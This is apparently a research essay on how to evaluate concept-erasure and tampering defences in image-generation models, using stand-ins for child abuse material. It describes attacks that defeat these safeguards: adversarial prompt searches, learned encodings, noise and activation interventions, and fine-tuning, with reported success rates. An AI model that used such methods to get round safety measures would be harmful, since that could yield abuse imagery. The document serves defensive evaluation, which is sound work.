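The fourth baseline is the model's behaviour when nobody asks for the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which proposes an erasure method called SCORE, defines C as 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. With X as the generated image, it requires that

P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0).

The distribution of images must be the same whether or not the prompt asks for the concept, so nobody can tell from an image which kind of prompt produced it. Equivalently, the mutual information between C and X is zero.

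A model can meet this condition and still produce the prohibited concept. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and draws the prohibited concept, a cat in a hat, on 30% of runs. Its images contain no information about the request, so it meets the condition exactly. An attacker still wins with 30% of queries, and needs nine independent queries for at least a 95% chance of getting the concept.

The SCORE paper's bound on adaptive adversaries nevertheless relies on this condition. The proof sketch shows that the adversary can't work out from the images whether the prompt contained the concept. But the adversary wrote the prompt and already knows whether it did, so the argument would fit a bit-guessing game but not the image game.

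Averaging over prompts can also hide prompts that reliably produce the concept. Suppose that, both among prompts that mention the concept and among those that don't, one in a thousand always produces it and the rest never do. The concept then appears at a rate of 0.1% in both groups. If nothing else about the images differs, independence holds, but an attacker who finds a working prompt succeeds every time. This example contradicts the SCORE paper's claim that adversarial prompts can't reintroduce dependence. In the paper's own experiment, 2.3% of adversarial prompts still worked on the edited model, and the paper concedes that new paraphrases may recover traces of a concept.

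*TEA* proves a bound that includes what the independence condition leaves out:

risk on prompts about the concept ≤ risk on other prompts + Δ.

The risk is the probability that the image shows the concept. Δ is the largest difference that any classifier in a suitable family can find between the text encoder's representations of prompts about the concept and its representations of other prompts. Suppose the encoder of the model that ignores its prompt gives every prompt the same representation. Δ is then zero, but the risk on other prompts is 30%, so the bound allows 30% on prompts about the concept too. For a useful guarantee, the developer must also keep the risk on other prompts low. One way is to make the edited model behave like the original on unrelated prompts, assuming that the original rarely produces the concept unasked.

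### Requiring the model to remain useful

A model that produces only grey squares meets all four baselines if the adversary can only prompt it. Its win rate is zero, its images are independent of the request, and it reveals nothing about its training data if the developer supplies the same grey-square model whatever the data. Cryptographers have the same problem with a scheme that encrypts every message as the same string, because an adversary learns nothing from the ciphertext but the intended recipient can't recover the message. Definitions of encryption therefore also require that decryption recovers the message.

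A definition for image models needs a matching requirement on permitted outputs. Let B be a distribution over permitted prompts, and let u_B(M) be the probability that model M produces an image that correctly shows what a prompt drawn from B describes. If M₀ is the model without the defence and M₁ the model with it, the requirement is

u_B(M₁) ≥ u_B(M₀) − η,

where η is the largest loss the evaluator will accept. If M₀ satisfies 90% of permitted prompts and η is 5 percentage points, M₁ has to satisfy at least 85%. The grey-square model fails unless M₀ was almost useless to begin with. Theorems about prompt filters need a similar condition, that harmless prompts get through.

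The evaluator should apply the usefulness condition separately to related and unrelated concepts, because a single average over all permitted prompts can hide damage to the related ones. Suppose 95% of the test prompts have nothing to do with cats or hats, while the other 5% ask for permitted things such as a cat without a hat. If the defence leaves the success rate on the unrelated prompts at 90% but cuts it from 90% to 10% on the related ones, the overall rate falls only to 86%, which still passes. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* separates the two groups and compares the original and edited models on the same inputs. But according to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), most benchmarks for concept erasure concentrate on how thoroughly the concept has been removed and do little to check whether similar, permitted concepts survive.

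A developer may knowingly give up some of the model's ability to generate permitted images. For example, a developer who removes all pictures of children from the training data can't expect the model to draw a child at a birthday party as well as before. The evaluator should still measure this loss. The evaluator should also test prompts that don't mention children, because Creţu and colleagues found that their filter made playgrounds harder to generate.

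People can judge whether each image matches its prompt, but researchers usually rely on automatic scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The CLIP score uses a separate model to estimate how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. One score can improve while the other worsens. *BARRIER* reports an FID of 14.13 and a CLIP score of 31.33 for the unprotected model. An erasure method called MACE improves the FID to 13.42 but lowers the CLIP score to 29.41, so the images look slightly more realistic as a set but match their prompts less well. UCE, which left one prompt in five working, barely changes either score (14.49 and 31.32). STEREO, which resisted the CCE attack far better, worsens both scores more than UCE does (15.70 and 30.23).

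According to *TEA*, an aggressive edit tends to damage permitted images, while strictly preserving the model's behaviour on permitted prompts leaves loopholes for an attacker. An evaluator who tested only security could easily miss the damage. In a *SCORE* experiment, removing the part of training that keeps the edited model close to the original on neutral prompts raised the FID from 14.3 to 20.4, but the rate at which a detector found the erased concept barely changed, from 0.4% to 0.6%.

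The security and usefulness measurements must also come from the same model with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could pass the security test with a version that refuses almost everything and the usefulness test with one that refuses almost nothing.

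## Deciding which images count, and using stand-in concepts

Every win rate depends on the labelling function L, the rule for deciding whether an image shows what the adversary wanted. The rule can follow a legal definition, the judgement of an ordinary viewer, or the standards of the people who want the images. Two evaluators using different rules can therefore report very different win rates for the same 1,000 images.

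A legal definition has authority, but someone still has to apply it to each image. United States law refers to a person under 18, but a generated person has no date of birth, so L can only record how old the person looks. Definitions also vary by jurisdiction. The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making or supplying a program for generating child sexual abuse images. For England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the images covered are indecent photographs, images that look like photographs, and "prohibited images", which can include drawings. For Scotland, only photographs and images that look like them are covered. A drawing could therefore count as a win in the game under the definition for England but not under the one for Scotland.

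Some legal definitions depend on facts that an image cannot show. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restricts AI systems that produce intimate images of adults as well as children. For adults, the restriction covers only realistic images of an identifiable person who has not consented to them. L receives only the image, so the evaluator has to specify separately whether the person consented.

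Ordinary viewers say what they see rather than applying a statute, so the evaluator has to turn their answers into wins and losses. Creţu and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an image showed the concept, on a scale from −3 to 3, and counted any rating of 1 or more as a win. Suppose five people rate an image 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1. If each rating counts separately, as in that study, the image contributes 0.6 of a win. It is a full win if a majority decides and a loss if all five have to agree. If ratings count separately but the cut-off is 2, the image contributes 0.2.

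An average win rate also doesn't show how viewers disagreed. A rate of 30% could mean that every viewer accepts three images in ten, or that three viewers in ten accept every image and the rest accept none. In the first case, an attacker needs nine queries (Q = 9) for a 95% chance of success. In the second, a lenient attacker succeeds on the first query and a strict one never succeeds, so Q = 9 is wrong for both.

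### Adding the adversary's requirements

Extra labels for what the adversary wants, such as a photograph or good quality, can change the win rate a great deal. In this invented example, the model and its 1,000 images stay the same throughout:

| Labels that must match | Winning images | Win rate r | Query count Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the concept | 300 | 30% | 9 |
| Shows the concept, looks like a photograph | 180 | 18% | 16 |
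| Shows the concept, looks like a photograph, good quality | 60 | 6% | 49 |

Each requirement an image must meet to count makes the model look more secure, even though the model hasn't changed. Accepting several values for a label, such as both photographs and drawings, makes it look less secure. Someone also has to set thresholds for quality and likeness, such as how sharp an image must be and how close the resemblance must be.

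In the experiments of Creţu and colleagues, the children in the filtered models' images looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. If the label covers anyone who looks under 18, many of the filtered models' images count as wins. Requiring an apparent age under 10 would reduce that number and make the filter look more effective.

### Whether "never" is a requirement anyone can check

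Creţu and colleagues conclude that a filter should not aim to prevent the material "in absolute terms", which "might not even be decidable". They mean that some images have no settled answer, not that no algorithm can solve the problem. Sexual conduct is an ambiguous notion, and their own raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child. They propose instead that the model should not generate images that perpetrators would find useful, so that it stops being an attractive tool.

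This proposal has the practical advantage of focusing on whether a defence would change what offenders do, and it allows for requirements, such as likeness to a particular child, that a yes/no label misses. But evaluators mostly lack the knowledge this requires. Creţu and colleagues call for new research on what offenders' collections contain, and say that without it nobody can be certain that a defence is a real barrier.

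One legal objection is that an image can be illegal whether or not any offender finds it useful. The definitions in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* don't mention usefulness. A crude picture can also still harm the child it depicts. And a developer who may choose the adversary's standards has an incentive to make them strict, since every extra requirement lowers the adversary's win rate.

The objection is right that some images are hard to label, but that doesn't make the clear cases ambiguous, and the ambiguous ones may be few. Creţu and colleagues used a set of 10,000 web pictures labelled for the presence of children, and annotators disagreed about 63 of them. In another set of 2,000, they disagreed about 15. Both figures are below 1%, though generated pictures can be much less clear than web pictures. An evaluator can handle doubtful cases by reporting two win rates, one that counts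 them and one that doesn't. If 40 images in 1,000 clearly show the concept and another 25 might, the win rate is between 4% and 6.5%. The ambiguity affects the result only if the limit falls in that range. The model fails a 1% limit and passes a 10% limit however the 25 are labelled.

Creţu and colleagues are right that "never" is too much to ask of a model, but an evaluator can allow for occasional failures through the permitted win rate, without narrowing the label. Similarly, according to the recitals of the European Union regulation (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles), a developer's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. This leaves room for a small failure rate without making any of the resulting images lawful.

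The pass mark should therefore use the broad, legal label, with the adversary's extra requirements reported beside it. A model that passes under the broad label also passes under any narrower one against the same adversary. The legal label is too narrow, however, if the adversary would accept images that the law doesn't cover, such as drawings, which the Scottish version of the offence leaves out. An evaluator who cares about those images has to widen the label to include them.

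### Human raters and automated detectors

Either human raters or a program must label every image, and raters cost about a hundred times as much. Creţu and colleagues paid raters $12 an hour. If a rating takes ten seconds, three ratings for each of 1,000 images cost about $100. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that estimates ages from faces, cost them a tenth of a cent per image, or $1 for 1,000 images, and took about half a second per image.

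An automated detector's mistakes matter most when wins are rare. The best detector tested that used only the picture, a model that answers questions about images, found 87.9% of the pictures of children in one dataset but wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others. If 10 of 1,000 generated images show a child, a detector with those error rates would find about 9 of the 10 and flag about 108 of the remaining 990, so a true rate of 1% would look like nearly 12%. An evaluator has to correct for both kinds of error before reporting r.

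Published accuracy figures also depend on the definition. Another team reported a 99.0% detection rate for a similar kind of model. Creţu and colleagues note that this team didn't count drawings of children and, among pictures of children, tested only those with certain words in their captions, which makes detection easier.

A program can judge the same image the same way every time, which people often don't. But it also repeats its mistakes, and an automated attack can gather images that trigger them. The detectors had accepted every image returned by Creţu and colleagues' prompt search, yet human ratings of those images gave query counts of 9 and 7 for the two filtered models. By the formula for Q, only about 30% of the ratings agreed with the detectors for the first model, and between 35% and 39% for the second. If the detectors had also decided the wins, both models would have appeared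 to lose almost every time.

People are therefore the better judges of a harmless concept, but some images would be unethical to show them. Creţu and colleagues, who had approval from an ethics board, told raters that the study was about labelling images, and afterwards that some of the images might have been AI-generated. They thought it wrong to send images of identifiable real children to outside raters without the children's consent, so they used five internal raters instead. They had taught the model those children's faces using public photographs of child actors from social media, and later wrote that ideally they would have asked the children and their parents for permission.

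When the prohibited concept is actual abuse material, asking people to rate the model's output would expose them to it and could make them party to a crime. An automated detector spares the raters, but somebody still has to check its accuracy on the same kind of material.

### When running the test is a crime

Creating abuse images to test a model can be a crime even if the tester deletes them immediately. In Britain, developers could be criminally liable for making and possessing such images for safety testing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). Creţu and colleagues ran no experiments on abuse material because generating it is illegal in the countries where they work.

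The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would extend the risk to step 1 of the game. It makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. An evaluator who fine-tuned a model for this purpose could therefore commit an offence before generating any images. The listed defences cover the prevention or investigation of crime, the intelligence services, and work for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A safety researcher might argue that testing prevents crime, but would have to prove it if prosecuted.

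The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, as SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) records, but that didn't bring the new offence into force. The official text still listed it as prospective in August. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's briefing for police forces, says parts of the Act depend on further regulations.

The British government has also proposed a way to test models lawfully. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) sets out amendments that would let ministers create defences, by regulation, for people they authorise to test AI models for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. PublicTechnology names AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates for authorisation. The defences would protect testers only once the regulations are in force and the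 testers are authorised, so Royal Assent alone would not make testing lawful.

From 2 December 2026, a European Union regulation prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material. For suppliers, the ban covers only systems intended for that purpose and systems that make such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. It applies to users only if they set out to generate the material.

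The prohibition has an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the person was legally entitled to do what would otherwise be an offence. According to the recitals, this includes legitimate red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) and evaluation to check whether a system complies. But the defence has to exist in national law, so an evaluator can't rely on the regulation alone. A developer may need evidence that its safeguards work but have no lawful way to test them on the real concept.

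### What a stand-in must share with the real concept

A stand-in is a harmless concept that the evaluator substitutes for the prohibited one. Creţu and colleagues used "a child wearing glasses", where "wearing glasses" replaces "sexually explicit conduct". They counted sunglasses, goggles and monocles as glasses.

The stand-in should combine children with another element, as the real concept does. In both cases, the filter removes pictures of children and leaves the other element in the training data, so the adversary has to make the model combine the two. "A red bicycle" would be just as harmless a stand-in, but the adversary's win rate on it wouldn't show whether removing pictures of children prevents anything.

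The added part should also affect how recognisable the subject is in a similar way to the part it stands in for. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see the person as a child. If the added part made no difference, the test would measure little more than whether the model can still draw children.

A stand-in may also be more common in the training data than the prohibited concept. Children in glasses are common in ordinary photographs, so a filter that misses some pictures of children probably leaves in some of children wearing glasses. Abuse material should be much rarer, and dataset builders have other ways to remove it, such as comparing images with a database of known illegal ones. Creţu and colleagues used a different stand-in, a Pokémon character released after the model's training, to imitate a concept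 entirely absent from the training data.

A mismatch can bias the win rate in either direction:

| Difference from the real concept | Likely error in the win rate |
|---|---|
| The training data contains more examples of the stand-in | Too high |
| The stand-in needs a simpler scene or pose | Too high |
| The stand-in makes a child harder to recognise | Too low |
| The stand-in requires a visible face and the real concept doesn't | Too low |

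A win rate that is too high makes a good defence look like a failure, and one that is too low makes a failed defence look safe. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models on the same stand-in removes some of the error. If both models' win rates are five times higher on the stand-in than on the real concept, the ratio between them is still correct, but it will be wrong if only one model's win rate is affected, as when complete examples slip through the filter.

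When the stand-in and the real concept differ in difficulty, a failing result is more likely than a passing one to hold for the real concept. Suppose the win rate is 30% for the stand-in and ten times lower for the real concept. Q rises from 9 to 99, but at 10 seconds an image the attacker still needs less than 17 minutes, so the defence fails. If instead a model just meets a 20-year limit on the stand-in and the real concept is ten times easier to produce, the attacker needs only two years.

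Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that "a child wearing glasses" is simpler than the real concept and leaves out much of it. Every image in their study had to show a face, many showed no body, and any bodies were clothed. The test therefore doesn't cover body poses or images without faces, which offenders may prefer because they make the child harder to identify. These gaps don't all bias the result in the same direction, so a single factor can't correct for them.

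An evaluator could use several stand-ins that differ in rarity and complexity, and check whether the verdict stays the same. This would be expensive because, as Creţu and colleagues note, even the unfiltered model may need a larger training dataset to produce a more complex stand-in. They also can't test their assumption that glasses are a fair substitute, since doing so would require generating the illegal images. A legally authorised tester could run the same game on glasses and on the prohibited concept, and publish only the two win rates.

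## Choosing which adversaries to test

Once the evaluator has decided what counts as a win, they must choose which adversaries to run. A model's result is the highest win rate that any adversary achieves, so adding an adversary can raise it but never lower it, and one successful adversary is enough to fail the model. A pass is always provisional, because an untested adversary might have done better.

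### The least an evaluator should test

At a minimum, if users can do something to the model, at least one adversary in the test has to do it too.

| Release | Adversaries to include |
|---|---|
| Closed-weight | Ordinary prompts, and prompts found by an automated search |
| Closed-weight with fine-tuning for sale | The same prompts, before and after fine-tuning through the provider's service |
| Open-weight | All of the above, plus searches that use the weights, chosen noise, interference with the model while it generates an image, and any change to the weights |

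Tests of closed models should also include automated searches. Mansi and colleagues distinguish static searches, which develop prompts without access to the target model, often using a substitute model, from adaptive searches, which optimise prompts against the target. The adaptive methods they describe require the target's weights, but an attacker can use the static ones against a closed model. A provider testing its own closed model can run adaptive searches as a precaution. These searches give the adversary more power than a customer has, just as the encryption game lets the attacker choose the messages.

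The tested system should match what users receive. A closed service should be tested with its filters on, because customers can't turn them off. An open model should be tested without any separate filter released alongside it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An evaluation that leaves the weights unchanged therefore misses the main threat.

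Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the parameters), merging two models, and quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely) as changes to the weights that can weaken a model's safeguards. People may weaken a safeguard unintentionally through routine changes, such as quantising a model to run it on a smaller machine.

A provider can correct a closed model after someone discovers a new attack, but can't recall the copies of an open one. An open model therefore also has to withstand attacks invented after its release, which no test before release can include. Developers often don't test against even the known attacks. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before its release.

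### How long to search

The experiment by Mansi and colleagues on search length used three versions of the SD-Turbo model, each protected by a different erasure method. ESD fine-tunes the weights, UCE calculates new weights from a formula, and TraSCE leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model while it generates. The researchers attacked each version with published prompt-search methods at budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and repeated the attacks with five random seeds.

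| Erasure method | Attack success rate, 100 queries | Attack success rate, 10,000 queries | Highest of the five seeds, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 queries would have seen no attack succeed against any of the three defences. At 10,000 queries, attacks succeeded about eight times as often against UCE as against ESD. Success rates were still rising at the largest query budget, and results varied more between seeds, so the experiment gives no basis for predicting what 100,000 queries would achieve. Making 10,000 queries is feasible, since it takes about 28 hours at 10 seconds an image.

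A failed search shows only that one method found nothing within its budget. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 produces the prohibited concept, and an adversary tries prompts at random. The chance of finding one that works is 2% after 100 prompts and 86% after 10,000, although the model is the same. A search that learns from its earlier attempts might need far fewer prompts, while one that tries the wrong kind of prompts might never succeed.

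The attack success rate depends on how many prompts work, where the adversary searches and for how long. A high rate is evidence of a weakness in the model, because other people can reuse the prompts that worked. A low rate may mean that few prompts work or that the search was poor. Mansi and colleagues note that one search method has repeatedly broken models on prompts that another had classified as safe. They propose adding a certificate, which is an upper bound on the failure probability that holds at a stated confidence.

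### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Longer searches may succeed because the model can still draw the concept, even though it no longer does so when asked. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt steers the model, so a request for the concept produces something else, but the model may still know how to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept unlikely. The prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model produces something close to it instead.

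Ordinary prompts can't distinguish an edit that removes a model's knowledge of a concept from one that leaves the knowledge in place. If the erased concept is "dog", a request for a dog can produce a coherent picture of something else after either kind of edit. A model also tends to produce a coherent picture from a meaningless string of letters, so a harmless picture doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

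Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and three artists' styles. They used four families of probes:

- Input searches look for an adversarial prompt, or learn a new numerical encoding to use in place of ordinary words.
- Context probes ask the edited model to fill a gap in a picture of the concept, or to finish an image that the original model began.
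- Noise probes add randomness while the image is forming, so that generation can leave its usual path.
- Tracing follows what the model draws in place of the concept as the edit gets stronger.

Every column except the last gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the share for unrelated concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

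| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Learned encoding | Unfinished image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
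| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

On ordinary prompts, every method kept the rate below 5%. With a learned encoding, the rate for UCE rose from 4.4% to 71.2%, which cuts the query count Q from 67 to 3, not counting the time needed to learn the encoding. RECE did almost as well as gradient ascent against adversarial prompts but failed on more than half of the images made with a learned encoding. STEREO had the lowest rate against adversarial prompts, but its rate was nearly six times higher when the model had an unfinished image to complete. Task Vector resisted both kinds of input search fairly well, but the edited model could still fill in a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

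Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and the two ESD variants behave like avoidance, while gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, behaves most like destruction. Tracing supported this, since gradient ascent tended to settle on one neighbouring concept as the edit grew stronger, while the ESD variants produced more varied replacements. But the categories aren't absolute, because in some individual cases the noise probe brought back a concept that gradient ascent or STEREO had erased, after both kinds of input search had failed.

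Gradient ascent and STEREO resisted most probes, but they also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised only about 52% of these concepts with either method, compared with 75% with UCE. This damage may explain part of the two methods' apparent security.

An adversary with the weights can also alter the model's internal activity during generation. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* using sparse autoencoders, networks that break the activity down into many features, few of which are active at a time. They looked for features whose response to a concept had weakened after erasure, and used the original model's responses to push the edited model back towards the concept. They could audit 67 combinations of an erasure method and a concept. The concept returned in 40 of them, meaning an automated detector found it clearly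 more often than after a matched random intervention. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but artistic styles and copyrighted content returned in 14 of 39.

These counts come from exploratory runs in which Shi and colleagues recorded a success if either of two ways of choosing where to intervene worked. The better of the two brought cats back in 76% of test images from a model edited with UCE. When the researchers fixed an intervention in advance and generated new images, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, or 15%. An evaluator who picks the strongest of many attacks should likewise measure its win rate again on new images, because its first result may be partly due to luck.

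The intervention also carries information about the concept from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, so its success doesn't prove that the knowledge survived the edit. The unfinished-image probe has the same weakness. An attacker who has the original model can use that model instead, so both techniques are more useful for diagnosing what an edit did than for estimating a real attacker's win rate.

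### Changing the weights

A defence for an open model can only make tampering harder. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers attacked such defences, the best withstood only several hundred updates to the model's weights.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight language models, five of which had added defences. They tried up to 40 configurations of each attack on each model, and scored the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (no useful compliance) to 1 (full, convincing compliance). They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The strongest qualifying attack on each model scored above 0.74.

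The limit on lost ability was necessary. Without it, one model complied with harmful requests, but its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, so its answers might have been of little use to an attacker. Defences can also reduce general ability. The defence TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had cut the model's general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

Weak attacks made some defences look far better than they were. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a shorter attack with much less harmful data, which reduced one model's score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every model with a defence tuned this way scored at least 0.82. A developer who reported only the weaker attack could have claimed an eightfold improvement that would not hold against a more determined attacker.

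TamperBench tested models trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a model may still have the knowledge needed to answer, so the attacker only has to remove the refusal. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology documents that might be relevant to biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects.

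The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments), more than ten times what models protected only after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the protections added after training.

The attack lasted about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, so in the terms of the security game, an adaptation time t₁ of 17 hours was not enough for it to succeed. Creţu and colleagues propose a much higher standard for open models, under which adaptation should take about as much effort as training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what an attacker could do with even a hundredth of the original training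 effort.

Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered models did well on questions about the removed subjects. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no defence they tested withstood an adversary who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

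Filtering has been less durable in image models, where Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can restore a concept even after perfect filtering. The difference remains unexplained, but Casper and colleagues offer a partial lead. In language models, filtering seems to last longer when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a niche topic or a simpler tendency, such as toxicity. A single visual concept may be closer to the simpler cases. If a model already draws hats and other animals, fine-tuning only has to teach it what a cat looks like before it can attempt a cat in a hat, whereas a biology test requires many separate facts.

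The experiments also measured success differently. An attacker who wants one image can discard dozens of failures, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured average accuracy over hundreds of questions. A filtered language model might reproduce a few dangerous facts and still score badly on average. Filtering also doesn't always work on language models; Casper and colleagues cite another team's finding that one form of it was ineffective for gpt-oss. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary both the kind of concept and the measure of success within one experiment.

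### A rule for choosing and reporting adversaries

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. List everything users of the release can do to the model. Include an adversary for each item and at least one who combines several, such as fine-tuning the model and then searching for prompts.
2. For each kind of access, choose attacks that work in different ways before adding variants of the same attack.
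3. Tune every attack against the defended model. Let it run until its success levels off or it reaches the time limit in the security requirement, and say so if the budget runs out first.
4. Check that the altered model can still produce good images, then measure the strongest adversary's win rate again on new images.
5. Report the highest win rate, along with every adversary tried, its access, its budget, the number of seeds and the results at several smaller budgets.

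Somebody other than the developer should choose at least some of the attacks, because defences have failed much sooner in independent tests than in developers' own. The conclusion should also state the limits of the search, so that another evaluator can check the result and try to beat it. For example, it could say "No adversary without the weights won more than 0.4% of queries after a search of 10,000, and the rate was still rising" rather than "The model can't produce a cat in a hat."

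Even careful evaluators can't yet report how much of the space of possible attacks their tests cover. According to Casper and colleagues, no testing framework comes close to including every known way of tampering with a model, and researchers don't know which attacks a test needs and which are redundant. They also lack a common unit for measuring an attacker's effort. Teams report steps, tokens or computing time, none of which includes the work of finding suitable training data.

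The variety of attacks matters as well as their number, because ten similar prompt searches may reveal less than one prompt search and one fine-tuning run. Even the attack that usually does best is not enough on its own. In *TamperBench*, the most damaging kind of attack produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, so a test that used it alone would have underestimated the risk for the other seven.

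An evaluator can hold out one kind of attack, estimate the highest win rate from the others, and then test whether the held-out attack exceeds it. For RECE, an evaluator using only adversarial prompts would have estimated a win rate of about 7%, then found that the learned encoding raised it to 58%. If the held-out attack adds little, the evaluator has some evidence that the known attacks overlap, but no evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

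## Estimating how often the adversary wins

Suppose an adversary produces 100 images, and 28 are labelled as wins because they show a cat in a hat. The best single estimate of the win rate r is 28%, which gives a query count of Q = 10. But another 100 images from the same adversary might contain 22 wins or 35, so the evaluator should report a range for r and a matching range for Q.

A standard way to get the range is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If each image wins independently with probability r, the chance of exactly k wins in N images is

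C(N, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of N. The lower limit of the interval is the r at which 28 or more wins would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the r at which 28 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 28 wins in 100, the limits are about 19% and 38%. Whatever the true r, intervals calculated this way contain it at least 95% of the time.

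Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the formula directly. The usual bell-curve approximation is unreliable when wins are rare. If the adversary never wins, for example, the approximation gives a range from 0% to 0%.

A win rate of 38% gives Q = 7 and 19% gives Q = 14, so the 100 images show only that Q is probably between 7 and 14. With 280 wins in 1,000 images, r would lie between 25% and 31%, and Q between 9 and 11. Ten times as many images make the range for r about a third as wide.

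The evaluator can pass a model only if the whole interval lies below the permitted rate, and can fail it only if the whole interval lies above that rate. Five wins in 1,000 images give an interval from 0.16% to 1.16%. If the permitted rate is 1%, this result is inconclusive, even though the measured rate is only 0.5%.

The calculation should count images rather than ratings, because each image is one attempt by the adversary, however many people rate it. Creţu and colleagues collected about five ratings per image and averaged them all to get r. If an evaluator treated 500 ratings of 100 images as 500 separate trials, a 28% win rate would appear to put Q between 8 and 11 instead of between 7 and 14.

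Intervals also matter when comparing adversaries. Creţu and colleagues reported query counts of 12 for the fixed list of prompts, based on 900 images, and 9 for the automated search, based on 100 images. If each image counts as one trial, the intervals are roughly 10 to 14 and 6 to 13. The search may have found better prompts, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose these sample sizes by simulation to detect small-to-medium differences in the raters' confidence, not to measure Q precisely.

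### When the adversary never wins

If the adversary wins none of N queries, r could still be above zero. The largest r that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a run of N failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05, so r is about 3/N.

The query count Q is the number of queries at which the chance that they all fail drops to 5%, so this equation also defines Q. At the upper bound for r, Q is exactly N. An evaluator who has seen no wins in 1,500 images can therefore claim that Q is at least about 1,500, or about four hours of attack at 10 seconds an image. To claim 20 years at the same rate, the evaluator would need about 63 million images without a win.

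Plain sampling thus can't show that an attack takes more effort than the evaluator has already spent. With 1,000 graphics processors, the evaluator could process 63 million images in about a week, but an attacker who rented the same machines could make as many queries in that time. Having human raters check the images would cost about $6 million, at about $100 per 1,000 images.

The evaluator can claim Q = N only because the confidence level and the attacker's chance of success are both set at 95%. To show with the same confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of winning within n queries, the evaluator needs about 58n images without a win. For 1,500 queries, that is nearly 88,000 images.

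The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly more conservative because it allows only 2.5% for error in each direction. With no wins in 1,500, its upper limit is 0.25% instead of the one-sided 0.20%, so it supports about 1,200 queries. One win in 1,500 raises the one-sided bound to about 0.32% and reduces the number of supported queries to about 950.

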